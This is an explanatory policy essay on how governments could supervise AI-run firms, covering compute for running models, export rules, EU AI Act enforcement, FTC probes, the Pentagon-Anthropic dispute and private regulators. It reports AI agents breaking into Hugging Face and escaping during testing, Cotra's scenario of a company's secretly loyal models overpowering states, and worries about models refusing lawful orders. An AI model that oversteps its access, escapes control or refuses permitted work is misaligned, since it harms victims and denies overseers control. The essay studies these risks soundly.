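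A similar rule could one day require data centres everywhere to refuse unregistered AI-run firms, but it would first have to survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to change the law. The rule is also too new for anyone to know whether data centres will obey it.

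### Running a firm on two servers

Controls on chips work best against companies that train large models. Running a finished model can take far less computing power. A language model processes text in fragments of words. If *N* is the number of the model's internal settings that are active for each fragment, and *D* is the number of fragments in its training data, then training takes roughly

6 × *N* × *D*

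calculations, and running the model takes roughly 2 × *N* calculations per fragment. The computing power used for training would therefore be enough to run the model on 3 × *D* fragments.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The computation used for that training would be enough to run the model on about 44 trillion tokens. An AI-run firm that processed a billion tokens a day, enough for 100,000 customer messages at 10,000 tokens each, would take about 120 years to process that many.

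DeepSeek's final training run used 2,048 chips for almost two months. Running the model at a billion fragments a day would take about nine H100 chips if each ran at a tenth of its theoretical speed. Two standard eight-chip servers would leave some room for the model's memory needs and would together draw about as much electricity as 15 to 20 American homes, so a regulator looking for unusual power use would miss them.

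The November 2026 rule would not cover them either, since its limit is almost 50 times higher. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 could run more than 8,000 firms of this size. Anyone can download V3, because DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The supply of new chips can therefore limit how many rogue firms there are and how large they grow, but it can't prevent a few small ones.

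A small firm would have more trouble getting the best models. Many developers keep their strongest models on their own servers and can refuse a customer, so a firm that depends on such a model can lose it in a day. A firm with an open model keeps it for good, but may fall behind lawful competitors that use newer ones. That disadvantage may not last long, since Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the best models by less than a year. It also matters more to a rogue firm that designs new drugs, which probably needs a leading model, than to one that sends out false invoices, which does not.

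Larger firms need more computing power. A firm that processed a trillion fragments a day with V3 would need about 9,000 chips. Few havens could supply that many, and they would be hard to hide. So a firm large enough to threaten a major economy would probably depend on data centres that a few governments can reach, unless future models need much less computing power for the same work.

### What the great powers have agreed

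Shulman's argument depends on a few great powers agreeing to suppress havens. The United States and China moved slightly closer to this in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments announcing regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commitment requires a government to shut down a dangerous firm or to punish a country that hosts one.

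The channel could still help against rogue firms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the limited results in September may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits.

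Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes Trump as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump has separately opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

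Wider agreements do not prevent firms from escaping to other jurisdictions. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it does not restrict trade with countries that haven't joined.

These talks took place without the trusted AI advisers that Shulman has in mind, so their modest results don't refute him. In 2026, the leaders of both countries were hearing conflicting advice about a danger that many people still doubted.

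### Protecting one's own firms

Even trusted advice might not persuade a government to act against a firm that benefits its country. Suppose a rogue firm causes $50 billion of harm a year, spread across countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The table uses invented figures to compare the host country's share of the harm with its gains from the firm.

| Host | Share of the harm | Host's loss | Host's gain | Better off closing the firm? |
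|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small haven | 0.01% | $5 million | $100 million in fees | No |
| Great power | 25% | $12.5 billion | $10 billion in profits and taxes | Yes |
| Great power that also gains an advantage over a rival | 25% | $12.5 billion | $15 billion, counting the advantage | No |

The small haven is the easier problem. The great power in the second row could pay the haven $100 million a year to expel the firm and save far more than that. Threatening the haven's banks would cost less and would not tempt other countries to become havens to get paid.

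In the third row, nobody strong enough to threaten the host is likely to find doing so worthwhile. Great powers can treat their own companies differently, as the United States already has. It obtained an exemption for them from the main rules of the minimum tax. Its November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Katten notes that recipients with American headquarters only have to file monthly reports. Both exceptions have reasonable grounds, since these companies are subject to American law. But other governments have to rely on the United States to enforce that law even when doing so would hurt American interests.

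No gain in the table would justify protecting a firm that threatened to kill everyone, as in Shulman's argument, but most violations by AI-run firms would be far less serious. A great power might also protect a firm because it underestimated the danger, which could easily happen if the firm were helping its army.

### Could a company overpower a state?

So far, firms have needed a state to protect them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a leading AI company could become powerful enough not to need one. As AI makes crimes and attacks faster, police and armies will need AI to defend against them. If one company's systems were far ahead of all others, a government might be unable to defend itself against that company without using the company's own systems.

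Her argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. The leading companies are only a few months apart. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every 120 days. A company 90 days ahead then leads by a factor of 2^(90/120), or about 1.7. If AI made research ten times faster for everyone, the measure would double every 12 days, and the same 90-day lead would be a factor of 2^(90/12), or about 180.

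The company could then sell its systems to the government while keeping them secretly loyal to its chief executive. Or it could keep the best systems to itself and use them to design weapons. Cotra thinks this could plausibly threaten even the American military.

To turn a lead on a measure of capability into military power, the company would need to build and test weapons, which takes factories, materials and time even with excellent designs. The government can also find the data centres that house the company's chips, and the chips stop without electricity. The danger is greatest if officials notice the lead too late or already depend on the company so heavily that they are afraid to shut it down.

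The English East India Company is the best-known precedent for a company with the power of a state. By a common estimate it had about 260,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it conquered much of India. But Parliament had been tightening its control over the company since 1773, and in 1858, after a large rebellion, Britain took over its territories and army. The company had overpowered states in India but not Britain, which had given it its charter and which it depended on for trade and naval protection. An AI company might likewise be more dangerous to a small haven than to the United States, and a government thinking of hosting one should consider whether it could ever make the company leave.

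Cotra suggests that governments could require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company had much better AI than its customers. They could also require models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Keeping several companies level with one another would also help, but she warns that a closer race leaves each less time to make its systems safe.

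Both remedies need an independent inspector, and they would work only in countries that adopted them. Selling every internal model would also give foreign governments and rogue firms access to those models, unless the seller could choose its customers. An American president who believed that the winner of the AI race wins everything might not want to share the country's best model with China.

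## Whether governments will have the capacity, the will and the restraint

A government that wants to supervise AI-run firms needs good AI models, staff who understand them, and legal procedures that finish while the result still matters. Its leaders must also be willing to act against companies that make the country richer. Shulman's argument assumes that most of this will follow once governments have honest assistants. If it does, officials will have tools they could also use against their own citizens.

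### Models and the people to run them

In the 2026 Cambridge survey, financial firms were twice as likely as their regulators to call their use of AI advanced. Other agencies have been adopting AI quickly, but from a low base. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. A tool that summarises letters and a tool that searches for fraud each count as one use.

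Price rarely keeps government agencies from using AI, but approval can delay them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to American agencies for $1 for the first year. Agencies normally need a security review before they can use an online service. The review used to take more than a year, but the government said in 2025 that it had cut the wait to about five weeks.

The length of the delay matters because models improve fast. If some measure of capability doubles every 120 days, an agency whose models are always a year old has about an eighth of the capability of a firm that buys each model on release. An agency with a five-week delay has about four fifths.

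Some officials get new models before the public does. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that an executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to leading models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some models before release since 2024, under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither arrangement necessarily helps an inspector find false invoices.

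Governments find it harder to hire experts than to get AI models. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140. Many were lawyers, economists or staff not involved in enforcement. METR alone employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The table shows Gardhouse and colleagues' findings on pay for technical staff.

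| Employer | Yearly base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, and over $724,000 in some roles |

A hundred experts at $330,000 each would cost $33 million a year, which is little by government standards. The Commission could fine a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue up to 36 times that amount. The main obstacle to hiring them is the Commission's employment rules, which fix pay and slow recruitment. The AI Office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs to test leading models, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

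AI could do some of the missing experts' work, but the office would still need people able to tell whether its AI systems were doing it well.

### Who enforces Europe's AI law

The EU's AI Act splits supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. If a Polish company ran a shop with an American developer's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a Polish authority would supervise the system built on it. If the developer had built both, the AI Office would supervise both but would need Polish help to use coercion in Poland.

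The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" uses. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk, so these duties would cover an agent that chose a shop's staff, but they would probably not cover one that set the shop's prices. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk and whether it meets the requirements. This is hard even in good faith. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. A body made up largely of industry representatives is writing the technical standards, which offer limited help. For instance, they describe how to measure accuracy but don't set a minimum.

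The Act's rules on human oversight have a similar gap. A company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor and stop it. A company that uses one must assign competent people to watch it, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to carry out the builder's other oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a stop button is enough for an agent, because someone has to know when to press it, and by then the agent may already have done something irreversible.

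### The first months of European enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face three weeks earlier became an early test of these powers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
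|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin |
| Late August | The AI Office sends developers its first formal questions |
| October | The Commission contacts OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins |
| 6 November | It sends both companies more detailed questions |
| Early December | It plans formal proceedings for that month or January |

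The August questions covered more than the break-ins. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

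Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, says that OpenAI and Anthropic did so. But she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Companies also can't report what they don't know, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that they sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

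It is also unclear how far the law covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts some research, but the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent questions and is studying the answers.

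Almost five months after the attack, the Commission was still at the first two of the five steps from violation to sanction. This is not unusually slow for a new office with new powers, and asking questions is a normal first stage. But a rogue firm that kept operating would have had those months to grow.

The Commission moved faster against apps that create fake nude images of real people. An EU ban on such systems took effect on 2 December. The same day, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about whether people could find or download the apps through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It could do so because another law already gave it power over a few large companies that the apps depend on for customers.

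An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their own models, including test results and the computing power they use. Better staff and software would help directly with these checks, but less with what comes after the Commission has established the facts.

### Why hearings and appeals stay slow

If a share *a* of an enforcement lag *L* consists of work that AI can do *k* times faster, the new lag is

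*L* × (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*).

Even with infinitely fast AI, the lag can't fall below *L* × (1 − *a*). This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a computer.

The EU's case against Google's shopping service shows how much delay could remain even if AI sped up investigations. The Commission opened the case in November 2010, and in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own service in search results. Google lost its last appeal in September 2024, more than seven years later. If AI had made the investigation ten times faster, the case would still have taken almost eight years instead of almost 14. Even this is optimistic, because part of the investigation was spent negotiating with Google.

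The appeals delayed the remedy much less than these figures suggest. Google had to change its conduct within 90 days of the 2017 decision, whether or not it appealed. The case took almost seven years to reach that deadline, and an investigation ten times faster would have reduced this to about 11 months. So whether a sanction takes effect during an appeal can matter more than how long the appeal lasts.

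Some of the delay protects people, because a firm needs time to read the accusation, find evidence and prepare an answer. An AI-run firm might do all this in an hour, so courts could reasonably give it shorter deadlines. But a human judge still has to understand the case, and witnesses, victims and owners may need longer than the firm's software does.

AI could also slow courts by making motions and appeals cheap to file. A court that can decide 100 cases a year can keep up with 95 new ones. If cheap legal software raises that number to 110, the backlog grows by ten cases a year, and after five years a new case waits an extra six months. Courts could use AI to sort evidence and draft routine orders, but more judges or limits on repetitive filings might help just as much.

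Legislation is slower still. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in common use, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, but as of 2025 it had not yet done so (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Its AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill.

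Legislators can act quickly when they agree. In February 2008 the British parliament took three days to pass a law allowing the government to nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank. The crisis had begun five months earlier with a run on the bank. AI can draft a law in minutes, but most of the time needed to pass one is spent persuading enough people to vote for it.

### Promises instead of rules

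The American government has mostly chosen to persuade AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on controlling the companies' most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies rather than regulating them.

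The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would form a monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

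A company that missed these deadlines would face no penalty under the accord. But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what courts regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can also sue companies for deceiving their customers, so a company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might be open to such a suit. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, however, which weakens the threat.

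The FTC is already investigating some of the signatories. News of its inquiry came a day after the signing (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The agency confirmed to CBS News that it has since issued subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

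The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from instructions they give their agents in security tests. He also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* considers more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation. The two roles could conflict, because the president wants American companies to win, and in 2025 he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members. States can act when a federal agency hesitates, and a company would have to influence many separate offices to escape them all. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law a day before the FTC's subpoenas became public.

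Companies also try to influence who makes the rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, announced in 2025 that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Europe, Gardhouse and colleagues report, critics complained that several American developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models.

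Such influence has limits. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although some large technology companies wanted the ban. According to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voter surveys suggest concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason. The new Congress could pass stricter laws, though the president could veto them.

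Foreign governments have their own reasons to hesitate before acting against American AI companies. Bloomberg notes that European proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission may therefore have to weigh the harm an American company did in Europe against the risk of a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

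### When the government needs its supplier

A regulator that uses a company's AI may find it hard to punish that company. Few developers make leading models, and some of those developers are under investigation. In a dispute, the government could lose a useful service and the supplier a large customer. Which side has more power depends on how easily each can replace the other.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case so far. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026, after negotiations failed, the Pentagon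 declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from military contracts.

The courts have disagreed about the two orders. On 27 August a California court struck one down, finding that it was illegal and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking in public about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to a mid-November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

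According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. The court held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law required this.

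A fraud investigator could depend on a supplier in the same way. If a developer's terms or training stopped a model from analysing certain records, the investigation might stall until the agency found another model. An agency can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, or by running an open model on its own computers and accepting somewhat worse performance.

The dispute also shows that a government can act quickly against a company it depends on. The Pentagon issued its order in one day, while the courts took almost six months to reject one part of it and almost seven to uphold the other. Other suppliers may conclude that not setting conditions is safer. That would make government AI more dependable for lawful enforcement but also remove one obstacle to abuse.

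### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way round governments' shortage of expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they describe private regulators that would compete for customers under government supervision:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
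3. Every AI company has to choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

A private regulator could match AI companies' salaries and adopt a new model the day it came out. It would also have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and less intrusive ways of checking firms. The government would supervise perhaps a dozen private regulators instead of thousands of firms.

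Firms might choose the most lenient regulator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for a similar problem. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

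The experiment suggests that private inspection can work if the firm neither chooses nor pays its inspector. Hadfield and Clark's proposal lets firms choose their regulator, because competition between regulators requires it, so it relies more on the government's checks. If a private regulator could earn an extra $5 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $40 million, the yearly chance of losing the licence has to exceed 5/40, or 12.5%, to deter leniency.

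Those checks can fail for years. A French company, PIP, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until 2010. TÜV Rheinland, the private German body that certified its quality controls, visited the factory eight times in ten years and announced its visits in advance. Testing a few implants would have exposed the fraud. For AI-run firms, the equivalent would be a regulator that reads a firm's reports but never tests the firm's agents. The government also can't judge a regulator by outcomes it can't measure, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem in Christiano's story.

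US states have so far mostly required disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not make them hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that both laws apply only to large developers and could miss capable agents built by smaller ones. A 2025 California bill, which did not pass that year, was closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

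The White House accord requires outside auditors, but each company hires its own. The same arrangement led to false reports in Gujarat. The companies could reduce the conflict of interest by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

### A state that can watch everyone

Tools that monitor firms can also monitor people. A program that reads every payment a shop receives also reads what each customer bought. Project Hertha tested its methods on simulated bank accounts that all belonged to individuals, although the same methods might one day help to find rogue firms.

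Earlier police states needed large numbers of people for surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had many informers and about 91,000 full-time employees, or one employee for every 180 of the country's roughly 16 million people. AI could read and analyse much of what people write for far less money. At an illustrative price of $1 per million fragments of text, analysing 10,000 fragments of a person's messages every day would cost $3.65 a year. Covering 100 million people would cost $365 million a year, less than half a percent of what the United States spends on intelligence.

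Forethought, a research group, is concerned about what happens when AI replaces soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse illegal orders or carry them out slowly. In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders when the president declared martial law, which may have prevented something much worse. An AI system that served whoever controlled it would remove this protection. Forethought argues that even a perfectly aligned system would be catastrophic if its user were planning a coup.

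The usual checks may not be enough to prevent this. Developers often can't see how a government uses their models, because contracts may forbid them to keep any data. Legislators may lack access to secret programmes or the expertise to understand them. Courts can also excuse procedural violations. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before excluding a supplier, but treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

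### What safeguards cost in time

Forethought proposes many safeguards. The Institute for Law and AI has focused on AI agents that refuse to break the law. The table gives estimates of how much the main proposals would delay an ordinary case against a firm.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Delay to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Log every official use of AI | Destroying evidence of illegal orders | Almost none |
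| Have software report suspicious uses to a court or a legislative committee | Secret misuse | Almost none, if the case can continue meanwhile |
| Require several people to approve the use of force | One official acting alone | Hours or days |
| Stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get | Watching people without a judge's permission | Days for each warrant |
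| Limit how much autonomous force one person commands | A coup | None in most cases |
| Train the government's agents to refuse illegal orders | Officials ordering crimes | None, unless an agent wrongly refuses a lawful order |

A short delay does little harm. If a rogue firm's activity doubles every 30 days, an extra day lets it grow by about 2%, while an extra two weeks lets it grow by 38%. A government could therefore tolerate a warrant that took a day but might struggle with one that took two weeks. It could shorten the wait by paying for more judges to be on duty.

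Automatic freezes are harder to reconcile with prior approval, because they are useful only if they happen within seconds. The law could let the software freeze a firm's account without prior approval and release the money automatically after 24 hours unless a judge confirmed the freeze. An honest firm would lose access to its money for a day at most, and officials could not keep a critic's account frozen by doing nothing. The rule would still need a limit on repeated freezes.

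Refusals are the most contentious safeguard. The appeals court in Washington accepted that a model's possible refusals could be a security risk, yet an agent that follows the law has to refuse some orders. Governments would have to determine whether an agent refused because the order was illegal or because its developer disapproved. Officials would also need a fast way to have refusals reviewed by someone other than the person who gave the order.

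Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that protect people without making the government much less capable. Some of its proposals could speed up enforcement. A complete log, for example, would give courts better evidence of how an agency reached its decision. Like Barak, Forethought wants legislators and judges to use AI more. If the executive automates and the courts don't, officials could freeze thousands of accounts in an afternoon while each owner waited months for a hearing.
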